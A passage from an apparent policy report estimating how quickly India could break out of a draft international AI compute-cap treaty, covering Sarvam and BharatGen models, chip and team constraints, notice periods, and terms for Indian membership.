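Very good engineers can make up for perhaps a five- to tenfold shortage of chips, judging by the best case on record. Indian teams haven't managed anything similar. Their models were at least a year behind the frontier in early 2026, and both inexperience and a lack of chips held them back.

### India's own models

The IndiaAI Mission chose 12 developers from more than 500 proposals to build domestic models, according to PIB. Two of them launched models around the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen, a consortium under the engineering institute IIT Bombay, launched Param2 on 16 February, according to Padmanabhan's *'Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI'* (2026). Sarvam launched two models two days later, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026).

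All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam 105B that gives

6 × 10¹⁰ active parameters × 1.2 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

The table compares the Indian models with DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024.

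| Model | Parameters, total (active) | Training tokens | Chips | Training time | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion (10 billion) | 12 trillion | about 4,096 H100s | part of a six-month allocation | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | 16 trillion | up to 4,096 H100s | part of the same allocation | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Param2 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | 22 trillion | about 512 H100s | 24 days | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
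| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s | under two months | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

None of the Indian pre-training runs exceeded the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, although Sarvam 105B came close and its later training stages added to its total.

Sarvam's models did poorly in independent tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger model 18 points on an index that combines many tests, and the smaller one 12. Sarvam's previous model, adapted from one by the French company Mistral, scored 8. Other open models with around 100 billion parameters scored between 22 and 33. The best American models scored in the high fifties that spring.

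Artificial Analysis points out that the rivals use more parameters per token, which would explain part of the gap. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which scored 33, uses only about 5 billion per token, half as many as Sarvam 105B.

The company's own results look much better. In Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the larger model beats GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size, on every test except a software engineering one. Artificial Analysis scores it five points lower than GLM-4.5-Air overall. On a hard test of working in a computer terminal, Sarvam 105B solved 1.5% of the tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5%. Sarvam 105B did better on other tasks that require a model to use tools, and it beat GLM-4.5-Air on the index for such work. Still, both sources show it to be weak at software engineering, one of the skills a state would most want in a model meant to speed up AI research.

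Sarvam AI also compares the larger model with o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, American models that were nine or ten months old at the time. The model beats Claude 4 Sonnet at competition mathematics but trails both American models by more than 20 percentage points in software engineering. These results and the independent scores suggest that Sarvam was at least a year behind the frontier, and quite possibly 18 months.

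There don't seem to be any independent results for Param2. The chip count in the table is inferred from the energy estimate in BharatGen's *Param-2-17B*, which matches exactly 512 H100s at 700 watts each. The consortium had used the same number before, according to its *Param 1-2.9B-Instruct*. With 512 chips, the Param2 run would have reached about 30% utilisation, which is respectable for a new team but below the 40% used in most breakout estimates.

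### Why more chips would not have been enough

Sarvam had far more computing power than it needed to pre-train its two models. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 H100s could have finished both runs in about a week, using about 4% of their capacity over six months. Sarvam used some of the rest for small trials, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It also built speech models.

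It probably lost a lot of time as well. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes early clusters that were unreliable during month-long runs, and standard training software that couldn't keep thousands of chips busy. NVIDIA sells the fix, so it has a reason to exaggerate these problems, but they are normal for a team on its first large run.

Sarvam probably has fewer than the 150 to 300 technical staff a competent run needs. Free Press Journal's *India's First Sovereign AI Startup* reports that the company has more than 100 employees, most of them in their twenties and early thirties, and some of those it profiles work on products. NVIDIA says its own engineers also helped Sarvam build the models, and an embargo would cut off that help.

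Analytics India Magazine reports that BharatGen wants to build a trillion-parameter model, a much more ambitious project than Param2, and has secured 13,640 H100s and close to ₹1,000 crore. It probably hasn't had all those chips at once, because the letter to the Mission's providers counted only 12,638 assigned GPUs across all users. Param2 needed only 512 chips, fewer than 4% of the 13,640. A team that has trained only at that scale would have to relearn much of the job on 13,000 chips, where some part fails every few hours.

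These results may understate what Indian teams could do, because both developers wanted affordable models for Indian languages. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said at the launch that most practical uses don't need a trillion parameters. But the focus on Indian languages can't explain much of the gap, since those languages made up only about a sixth of Param2's training data and English made up half.

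### How long newcomers took to catch up

Sarvam, DeepSeek and xAI all started in 2023. DeepSeek released V3 about a year and a half later, and it was close to the best models of the time. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek reported that it never had to repeat part of the run.

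DeepSeek's engineers saved a great deal of computation. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 did better on most tests with less than a tenth of that computation. If methods improve threefold each year, five months of ordinary progress would explain a factor of about 1.6, leaving a factor of roughly seven for DeepSeek's skill. This somewhat overstates that skill, because Meta deliberately chose a simpler and less efficient design to keep training stable.

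DeepSeek had more experience than its founding date suggests. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, that had been running large GPU clusters for several years and had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their export. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training of V3, not the earlier experiments. V3 therefore shows what an experienced team can do with 2,000 chips, and a new team with the same number would do much worse.

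xAI bought its experience. Its dozen founders included researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, and it announced its first model four months after introducing itself to the public in July 2023. That model was well behind the frontier. xAI caught up only in February 2025 with Grok 3, which it trained on the Memphis cluster it had built in a matter of months. Outside estimates put the training compute at several times 10²⁶ FLOP, around a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3.

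xAI and DeepSeek each took about a year and a half to get near the frontier, although xAI used a hundred times as much computation. Hiring experts helped xAI produce a first model within months, but its huge supply of chips didn't make the rest of the process much faster than DeepSeek's. Two successes are weak evidence, and other start-ups hired well, raised large sums and never caught up.

A state that could recruit a core of experienced engineers might need 12 to 18 months to become good at very large training runs. Without such people, two to three years seems more likely. Sarvam was two and a half years old when it launched its models, though it had thousands of chips only for the last part of that time. Its engineers have now made some of the usual mistakes, so a government that recruited them would start with some experience.

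### Can engineers replace chips in research?

A breakout team that only copies known methods needs competent engineers and enough chips. To match the frontier with fewer chips, it also needs researchers to find better methods. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. At zero, neither can replace the other, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the easier it is to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

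Suppose that an ordinary laboratory has one unit of computing power K and one unit of labour L, and that both count equally. A common formula for its research output is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. The ordinary laboratory has an output of 1. The table shows what happens to a laboratory with ten times as many engineers. (The rows for 1 and 0 use the formula's limits.)

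| Elasticity σ | Output with the same number of chips | Output with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The last column is closest to India's position. At the top value, a state with many engineers and few chips would do more research than an ordinary laboratory, while at the bottom value its extra engineers would be useless.

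Both extremes come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The study compares research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. As compute became far cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labour and compute replace each other easily.

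Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its latest model. Chips became cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than salaries. If engineers could replace experiments, the companies should have shifted towards engineers. They didn't, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

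The second estimate is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company and year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimated elasticity depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices. A value near zero may mostly reflect that fast-growing companies kept hiring while chips became cheaper. The first estimate relies on the same assumption, and both use only 27 observations and headcounts that include sales staff. Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right.

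An earlier estimate suggests that engineers can make up for more of the missing chips. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) estimates that 10% more labour yields about 8% more AI research, an elasticity of 0.8. (This is a different kind of elasticity from σ.) If compute accounts for the other 0.2, ten times the engineers with a tenth of the chips would produce about four times as much research. But the estimate covers AI research in general, much of which never needed a very large cluster.

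More recent work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped write, still treats a shortage of chips for experiments as a possible bottleneck whose strength nobody has established.

In a breakout, good engineers could probably make up for missing chips well in small experiments but badly near the frontier. A trial using a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 1,000 H100s about three days, so a state with that many chips could do more than 100 a year. Good researchers learn more from each trial because they choose better ones. But it is hard to know which results will hold with a thousand times the compute, and only the few people with experience of large runs can judge that well.

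### A model with no headcount

Gan leaves the number of researchers out of his model altogether. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress depends on how capable its AI already is and on its research compute raised to the power 0.5:

rate of progress = productivity of research at the current capability × (research compute)^0.5

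In this formula, speed grows with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. A state with 1% of the leader's research compute would advance at 10% of the leader's speed if both had equally capable AI. The square root reduces the disadvantage of having few chips, but the formula doesn't count workers, so India's 260,000 AI workers don't raise its predicted speed.

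A follower also gains from diffusion, which in Gan's main calibration closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. Under the square-root rule, a developer with 1.7% of the leader's research compute would work at that speed. Even so, the follower in Gan's calibration catches up in 12 months.

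India's engineers could speed up diffusion, the process by which a country absorbs foreign methods. In the simple catch-up formula, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8, which is almost exactly the effect of giving the follower four times as much research compute. If a large and skilled workforce could double that rate, it would make up for a great many missing chips.

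Sarvam's models show how far a new team can get by adopting other developers' methods. They use a memory-saving design and a reinforcement-learning technique that DeepSeek published in 2024, along with an idea from the Chinese company MiniMax that was less than a year old. The methods reached India quickly, but the models still trailed Chinese ones of similar size. Gan's diffusion term represents the spread of capability itself, so it assumes that a follower gets the results along with the method.

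The 81% is also an inference from two judgements, not a measurement. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they would require. In a simpler version of the model, a four-month lag implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag implies 58%.

In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens a follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Under the square-root rule, that cut in speed would require taking away 44% of the follower's research compute. For states trying to slow a follower, keeping methods and model files secret could therefore be about as useful as export controls, at least if the follower relies mainly on copying.

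Gan's formula leaves out the number of engineers, which makes sense because the model starts at a point when AI can already do the engineering. For a breakout that began today, the formula undervalues engineers to the extent that AI can't yet replace them.

### When AI does the engineering

The leading companies report that AI already does much of their engineering. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, based on ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight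 hours still needed human intervention.

Having AI write most of the code doesn't make research several times faster. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people had to do the other 20%, a project would finish at most five times faster, and experiments would still take as long as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds on this idea with a model in which the tasks that only humans can do hold back all the others, and their share shrinks as AI improves. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, so the real limit could be tighter.

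Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, has made AI research 9% more productive. Progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if the gain were at least 15% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it four times as productive. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

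*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes a more direct test, which gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the companies' own reports that AI is better at carrying out research than at directing it.

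AI is replacing the supporting engineers that India has in abundance, which reduces the value of its large workforce. A state with few engineers can get similar help from a model that anyone can download, and running it doesn't take many chips. At the speeds DeepSeek reported in early 2025 for its own servers, 1,000 H100s could probably run more than 10,000 copies of its model at once. Chips running the model couldn't run experiments at the same time, so a state with few chips would have to choose between more AI workers and more tests of their ideas.

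India's shortage of experienced researchers is more likely to last, at least until AI can decide which small trials to trust and what to do when a large run goes wrong. Such a system would help India more than it would help the United States, which already has many experienced researchers. But if anyone could download it, Pakistan or Brazil would gain as much as India, and India's huge workforce would no longer set it apart from other countries with few chips.

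## India's breakout time and what it means for an agreement

India could exceed the draft treaty's cap in about six weeks. It would need roughly three years to match the frontier with the chips it already has, a year and a half if its firm orders arrive, and four years if suppliers stopped all deliveries on the first day. All of these figures include guesses, the biggest being how long India would need to build a team that can manage a very large training run.

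### The assumptions

India can gather chips and recruit engineers at the same time, so only the slower of the two delays the start of training. The training run follows, along with whatever time the team loses to mistakes:

breakout time = the longer of (assembling chips) and (assembling a team) + training time × (1 + share lost to failures)

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | 25,000 H100s at one site | The IndiaAI Mission's operational GPUs, generously treated as identical and pooled |
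| Speed at 40% utilisation | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 25,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 |
| Assembling chips | 8 months | Up to 6 months to prepare an industrial site, then 2 to install the chips |
| Assembling a team | 15 months | Middle of the 12 to 18 months that a team with an experienced core might need |
| Time lost to failures | 25% of training time | A guess |
| Cap | 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft treaty |
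| Frontier | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 |

The frontier figure is more than a year old, and today's best models probably took more computation, but better methods now let a follower reach Grok 4's level with less. The 25% allowance for failures is uncertain because DeepSeek lost almost no time on its final run, while a new team could lose months.

### Passing the cap

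A cluster of 4,096 H100s, the size that Sarvam used, would deliver 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. Pooling the chips would cut this to 28 hours, but moving the servers would take eight months to save six days, so India wouldn't do it. Sarvam's engineers have already trained a model with 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so they wouldn't need 15 months of practice. India would need about six weeks, allowing a month for preparation, a week for training and a second week in case the first run fails completely.

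The same cluster would need only 17 hours to pass the treaty's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of older models.

Other proposals set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development, lists one with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and two with a cap of 10²⁷. If India pooled its chips, it would need 12 days of training to pass the 10²⁵ cap and more than three years to pass the 10²⁷ cap. India's breakout time therefore depends more on where negotiators set the cap than on anything India does.

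The two proposals with the highest caps also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. India's pooled chips would have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁹, so they would exceed the lower limit as soon as engineers connected them. A speed limit is much better for inspectors than a cap on training, because India would break it in month 8, while still far from having a dangerous model. To prove the violation, inspectors would only need to find a building full of chips.

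### Matching the frontier

The existing chips would need 585 days, or 19 months, to deliver 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Failures stretch this to 24 months. The team needs 15 months before it can start, which brings the total to 39 months. The chips would be ready after eight months, and the team could spend the next seven practising on them.

Under more favourable assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, 50% utilisation and a team that is ready in 12 months), India would need only 22 months. With less luck, it could easily need five years.

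India's firm orders would add a lot of computing power. AM Intelligence's first order, of Vera Rubin chips, equals about 36,000 H100s. If its second order is for similar chips and half of them stay in India, that adds another 40,000, and the cloud that Yotta is building adds at least 40,000 more. Together with the Mission's chips, India would have about 140,000 H100-equivalents, most of them running by the middle of 2027. (Treating them as one cluster is even more generous than before, because they are of several types and will stand in several cities.)

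With 140,000 H100-equivalents, training takes 104 days, or just over four months when failures are included. The breakout time falls to 19 months, including 15 months for the team to prepare. If Yotta also closes its deal for 95,000 chips and finds the power for them, India would have about 440,000 H100-equivalents and a breakout time of 16 months. Tripling the chips would save only three months because the team would still be learning when the chips were ready.

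Chips matter more in Gan's model, where the follower doesn't have to build a team first. Giving the follower as much computing power as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4.

An embargo on the first day would leave India with the 25,000 chips it already has and no spare parts. If 1% of the remaining chips failed each month, 14% would be gone by the time training began. The training run would then take 33 months instead of 24, bringing the total breakout time to 48 months. The lack of spare parts accounts for only nine months of that. Most of the delay from the embargo comes from blocking the chips India has ordered, which would have brought the total down to 19 months.

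### What changes the result

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Existing chips only | Firm orders arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 months | 19 months |
| Twice as many engineers | 37 to 39 months | 19 months |
| Half the experienced core, leaving too few | 54 months | 34 months |
| Half the chips | 63 months | 24 months |
| A team as efficient as DeepSeek's | 18 months | 16 months |
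| Starting from an open-weight model | 20 months | 16 months |
| Experienced team already in place | 32 months | 12 months |

Doubling the number of engineers would barely shorten the breakout time, because they could speed up the training run only by finding methods that need less computation. In the kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use, with people and chips equally important at the start, doubling the researchers raises research output by between zero and 47%. Suppose that ordinary research during the preparation reduces the computation needed by 20%. With 47% more research, the reduction would be 28% and the run would be a tenth shorter, which is about two months with the existing chips and two weeks with the ordered ones.

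Halving the experienced core could have no effect on the project or could harm it more than anything else, depending on how many experienced people were willing to join. If 125 were willing, India could lose half of them and still fill a core of 20 to 50. If only 25 were willing, about 12 would remain, and the team would need two to three years (30 months in the table) to learn what the missing people knew.

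India may already be in this position. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget (cited by Scher and colleagues). If 5% of them live in India, that is at most seven people. Luan was talking about leaders, and a core also needs experienced people below that level, but his number is a reason to think the main estimate of 15 months is optimistic.

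While India has few chips, better engineers would help it far more than additional ones. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have cut the compute they needed by a factor of about seven through skill. A team that could repeat this would shorten India's training run from 19 months to less than three. Once the chips on order arrive, the same skill would save only three or four months.

Starting from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, saves almost as much. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. India could begin its breakout less than a year behind the frontier. The table is based on India needing a fifth of a full frontier training run to close the rest of the gap. If it needs half, the total with existing chips is 27 months instead of 20. Extra training might not close the gap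 at all if the downloaded model is too small or its design too old, and India would then have to start from scratch.

The last row deserves the most attention from other governments. India could build an experienced team long before it decided to break out, by funding companies like Sarvam to train larger models for ordinary commercial reasons. If the team is ready and the ordered chips arrive, India needs 12 months to break out. If it also starts from an open-weight model, it needs nine.

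India's breakout time also depends on the date of the agreement. If the leaders stopped only after training a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, India's existing chips would need 20 years to repeat the run with the same methods. With a later agreement, India would have to match a larger training run but would have more time to buy chips.

### Is four months' notice short enough?

Finke recommends that members of an AI agreement be able to withdraw with four months' notice. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed, which would leave India outside. He thinks it more likely that every capable state would join, but plans for the worse case. In his scenario, an outsider that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to resume their own development before the outsider overtakes them.

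Against an outsider, a short notice period is therefore safer than a long one, because members have to respect the limit until the notice period ends. Finke bases his figure on Epoch AI's data, in which the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The fastest planned build for a gigawatt site is 12 months. A four-month notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

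Finke sets the limit at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run, so the estimates for matching the frontier are the right ones to compare. The answer depends on when the members notice. If they notice only when training starts, they have this much time:

| Scenario | Breakout time | Time left when training starts | Is four months' notice short enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
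| Existing chips only | 39 months | 24 months | Yes, easily |
| Embargo from the first day | 48 months | 33 months | Yes, easily |
| Firm orders arrive | 19 months | 4.3 months | Barely |
| Firm orders and Yotta's planned chips arrive | 16 months | 1.4 months | No |
| Firm orders arrive, open-weight start | 16 months | 0.9 months | No |

Noticing earlier solves the problem in every row. If the members discovered the project in month 8, when India gathered the ordered chips in one place, they would have at least eight months left. They would probably notice by then, because AM Intelligence's American customer would complain if India took the chips. But if India already had an experienced team, training would also start in month 8, so noticing the gathered chips would give the members no earlier warning.

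Finke makes a pessimistic assumption about countries like India, that they would break out as soon as they finished a data centre. They would still have to train the model, and a new team would have to learn how. Even if India finished a data centre in Finke's four months, it would need another three years to train the model with its existing chips.

None of this helps against a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which India could finish in six weeks. But India would gain too little from such a run for any sensible government to abandon the agreement over it.

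Scher and colleagues worry more about members that leave to race, so their draft treaty requires 12 months' notice. Before leaving, a state must hand over its large chip clusters or destroy them under supervision. If India's orders had arrived, 12 months would be too long for the other members to wait, since they would have only 11 months left even if they noticed in month 8. The United States and China could avoid the wait by agreeing in the Executive Council to raise their own training limits, without anyone withdrawing. If they didn't agree, both would remain bound by the notice period.

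Members could also respond without training anything. The draft allows sanctions against outsiders as well as members, followed by sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. India, unlike those two countries, has nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb a data centre in Hyderabad wouldn't be very credible. An embargo is the most realistic quick response, but it works only if it starts before the chips reach India.

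### Indian views on limits

India's membership would be valuable for more than its own chips and engineers, because it would bring the drafters closer to being able to remove the withdrawal clause, one of the agreement's weakest points. Finke writes that he wouldn't recommend such a clause at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A detailed Indian proposal for limits already exists, though the government didn't write it. In *India's AI Gambit* (mid-2025), Waslekar, who heads the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, suggests that India lead developing countries in proposing a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP on training and 10²¹ on inference (the use of finished models). The cap would initially last ten years, with reviews every five. NatStrat, a Delhi research centre led by a former deputy national security adviser, also published the essay, so the idea has at least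 reached people close to the government.

Waslekar's cap is 10,000 times the draft treaty's and 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. India's existing chips would need 32 years to reach it, and even the 140,000 H100-equivalents would need almost six. He presents the high cap as an advantage because money, energy, hardware and talent would limit India long before the cap did. He wrote that the cap was 100,000 times the compute used to train India's language models. Sarvam's largest model has since reduced that ratio to about 14,000, which doesn't change his argument.

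The proposal is weak as a safety measure. It would have allowed every model trained by the time he wrote. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they would go from Grok 4's level to the cap of 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two years, and the cap would then restrain the leading companies. But those companies could first build systems far more capable than the ones the draft treaty is meant to prevent. The proposal is more useful as a sign that India might accept a limit that slows the leaders and leaves India room to catch up.

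Waslekar calls his plan an inverse of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognised five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and required every other state that joined to forgo nuclear weapons. India refused to sign and has called the treaty discriminatory ever since.

India mostly objected to unequal rules. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same ban on everyone, then declared a stockpile and destroyed it under international inspection. India would be much more likely to join an AI agreement that treated its members equally.

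The draft treaty treats them equally in some ways. Its training cap would bind the United States and China as strictly as India. But its preamble and main commitment follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an Indian diplomat would find several familiar problems:

- The United States and China could amend the treaty by agreeing with each other. Other members could make suggestions, which the two would be free to ignore.
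- Any Indian training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors standing in the Indian data centre. India and China fought a deadly border clash in 2020.
- The council could limit the world's production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth. India would then stay close to its current share, which is well below 1%.

The last problem most resembles the 1967 cut-off date. A country that is ahead gives up very little under a rule that freezes everyone's position.

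Many Indian experts also doubt the danger that the treaty is supposed to prevent. In a report for the Strategic Foresight Group, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) quote researchers who care far more about bias, fraud, surveillance and unequal access. One of them, the AI ethicist Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, says that existential risk "will never be central to India's discourse". A neuroscientist at the engineering institute IIT Madras compares AI to nuclear energy, which also once seemed to threaten humanity's existence, and points out that humanity has survived.

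The government has gone further than these researchers. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 list loss of human control and threats to national security among the risks to manage. Waslekar and colleagues want the government to support international "red lines" for dangerous systems and to require a national security report for every AI model developed in India or imported. They also want it to at least double the number of GPUs by 2028 and use AI for scientific breakthroughs, so Indian strategists who take the risks seriously don't necessarily want India to do less AI development.

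Many other governments share India's doubts. *The Delhi Gap*, by Leicht, describes a split at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. Most governments treated AI as a useful product whose progress would soon level off, and wanted cheap, good-enough systems of their own. The leading AI companies and part of the American delegation expected far more powerful systems soon. Leicht argues that other governments distrust this forecast because the people making it are also trying to sell them something. He shares the companies' view, but admits that their incentives give buyers a reason to be suspicious.

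Leicht expects governments to react to accidents and lost jobs, which may come long after the systems that cause them. He doesn't expect better models to change many minds.

This scepticism makes India less of a threat but also harder to recruit. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't spend billions of dollars and risk an embargo to build it, but it also has little reason to accept foreign inspectors to prevent it. An event that changed India's mind could persuade it to sign an agreement, but could also persuade it to start a crash programme, so negotiators would do better to reach terms with India before that happens.

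### Terms that could bring India in

The obvious offer to India is access to chips in return for inspection. The draft treaty would cut outsiders off from new chips, so India would face the embargo scenario if it stayed outside. The embargo would hurt its hospitals and software companies as well as any secret project.

India has accepted a similar bargain before. After its first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it for decades. In 2008 they lifted most of the restrictions without requiring India to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to permanent international inspection.

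The precedent has a serious flaw, though, because India kept the other eight reactors and its weapons programme away from the inspectors. A similar exemption for military computing would ruin an AI agreement, since a military site with only 1,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's cap in a month.

Selling India more chips also shortens its breakout time if it later expels inspectors. With 140,000 H100-equivalents it would need 19 months, half as long as with its present stock. The rule that departing members must surrender their chips wouldn't help much against a state that kept them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The chips could stay in a third country and serve Indian users over the internet, or they could require regular permission from several governments to keep working. India would probably dislike both, because they would let foreigners cut off its access to AI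 in a crisis, which Waslekar and colleagues already worry about.

A better option is to sell India chips that can run models but can't easily train them. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow large data centres in India as long as the connections stayed slow. India's official strategy is mostly about applications, which need chips that can run models. If India broke the agreement, its engineers would first have to install a high-speed network. That might take only a couple of months, but inspectors would see it or notice that India had locked them out. The other members would also give up little, since an additional 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.6% of the world's total.

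Waslekar suggests a shared international laboratory for research on science, health and climate, modelled on the fusion project ITER, of which India is a member. He would add training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. The plan would give India the status it wants, but it could also give Indian researchers experience of very large training runs, which is what India most lacks for a breakout. If they went home with that experience, India's breakout time with the ordered chips could fall from 19 months to 12. A laboratory that only applied existing models to scientific problems would avoid most of this risk.

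India would probably also want a say in the rules. Scher and colleagues would allow more members on the Executive Council, including states with "specific leverage over AI development". A seat for India would address its main complaint about unequal treatment, but it would also add a third veto, and other large countries would probably demand their own. Letting India choose its inspectors from an agreed list would be a smaller concession. The draft already gives members this right for surprise inspections of suspicious sites, though not for the approval of training runs.

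An end date is another possible concession. The draft treaty has none, while Finke proposes a five-year agreement, with a possible two-year extension if the members can't agree on what comes next. A country that hopes to catch up would accept a five-year agreement much more easily than a permanent one. But an end date would also give India a reason to spend the five years buying chips and preparing a team, and once the agreement expired, it could start without breaking any rule.

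Negotiators could also change how they describe the agreement's purpose. Waslekar and colleagues are most alarmed that terrorists might use AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and they expect the United States, the EU and China to share this concern. India could support limits on models that could help terrorists make a pathogen even if it doesn't believe in superintelligence. But such a model might need far less computation than a frontier one, so an agreement meant to prevent this would have to control finished models as well as large training runs.

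Access to chips is still the strongest offer, but its value depends on timing. Indian companies can now buy as many chips as they can afford, so a promise to keep selling would give the other members little leverage. Leicht expects computing power to become scarce within a few years, which would make guaranteed supply worth more. An agreement that stopped sales to outsiders would make it worth more immediately, unless India had already filled its data centres during the negotiations.

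## Canada, Israel, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran compared with India

Canada, Israel, Brazil, Pakistan and Iran also have many AI engineers relative to their supply of chips, though each has only between a tenth and roughly half as many engineers as India. To get more chips, Canada and Israel would need more electricity, Brazil would need money, and Pakistan and Iran would need permission from the US government, which Iran has no realistic prospect of getting. The table also includes the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of capital but few engineers of its own.

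| State | AI workers | AI authors and inventors (with PhDs) | AI chips, in H100-equivalents | Main obstacle to more chips | Net flow of authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 260,000 | 50,460 (9,300) | 25,000 in the IndiaAI Mission | None now, an embargo in a crisis | −203 |
| Canada | at least 117,000 | 31,450 (11,500) | about 170,000, mostly foreign-owned | Electricity | −85 |
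| Israel | 31,000 | 5,190 (1,700) | about 10,000 | Electricity | −23 |
| Brazil | 30,000 | 11,100 (2,000) | not established | Money | −43 |
| Pakistan | 31,000 to 42,000 | not covered | not established | Money and an American licence | not covered |
| Iran | 23,000 to 29,000 | not covered | not established | American embargo | not covered |
| UAE | 23,000 to 29,000 | 3,090 (1,000) | not established | American licence | +31 |

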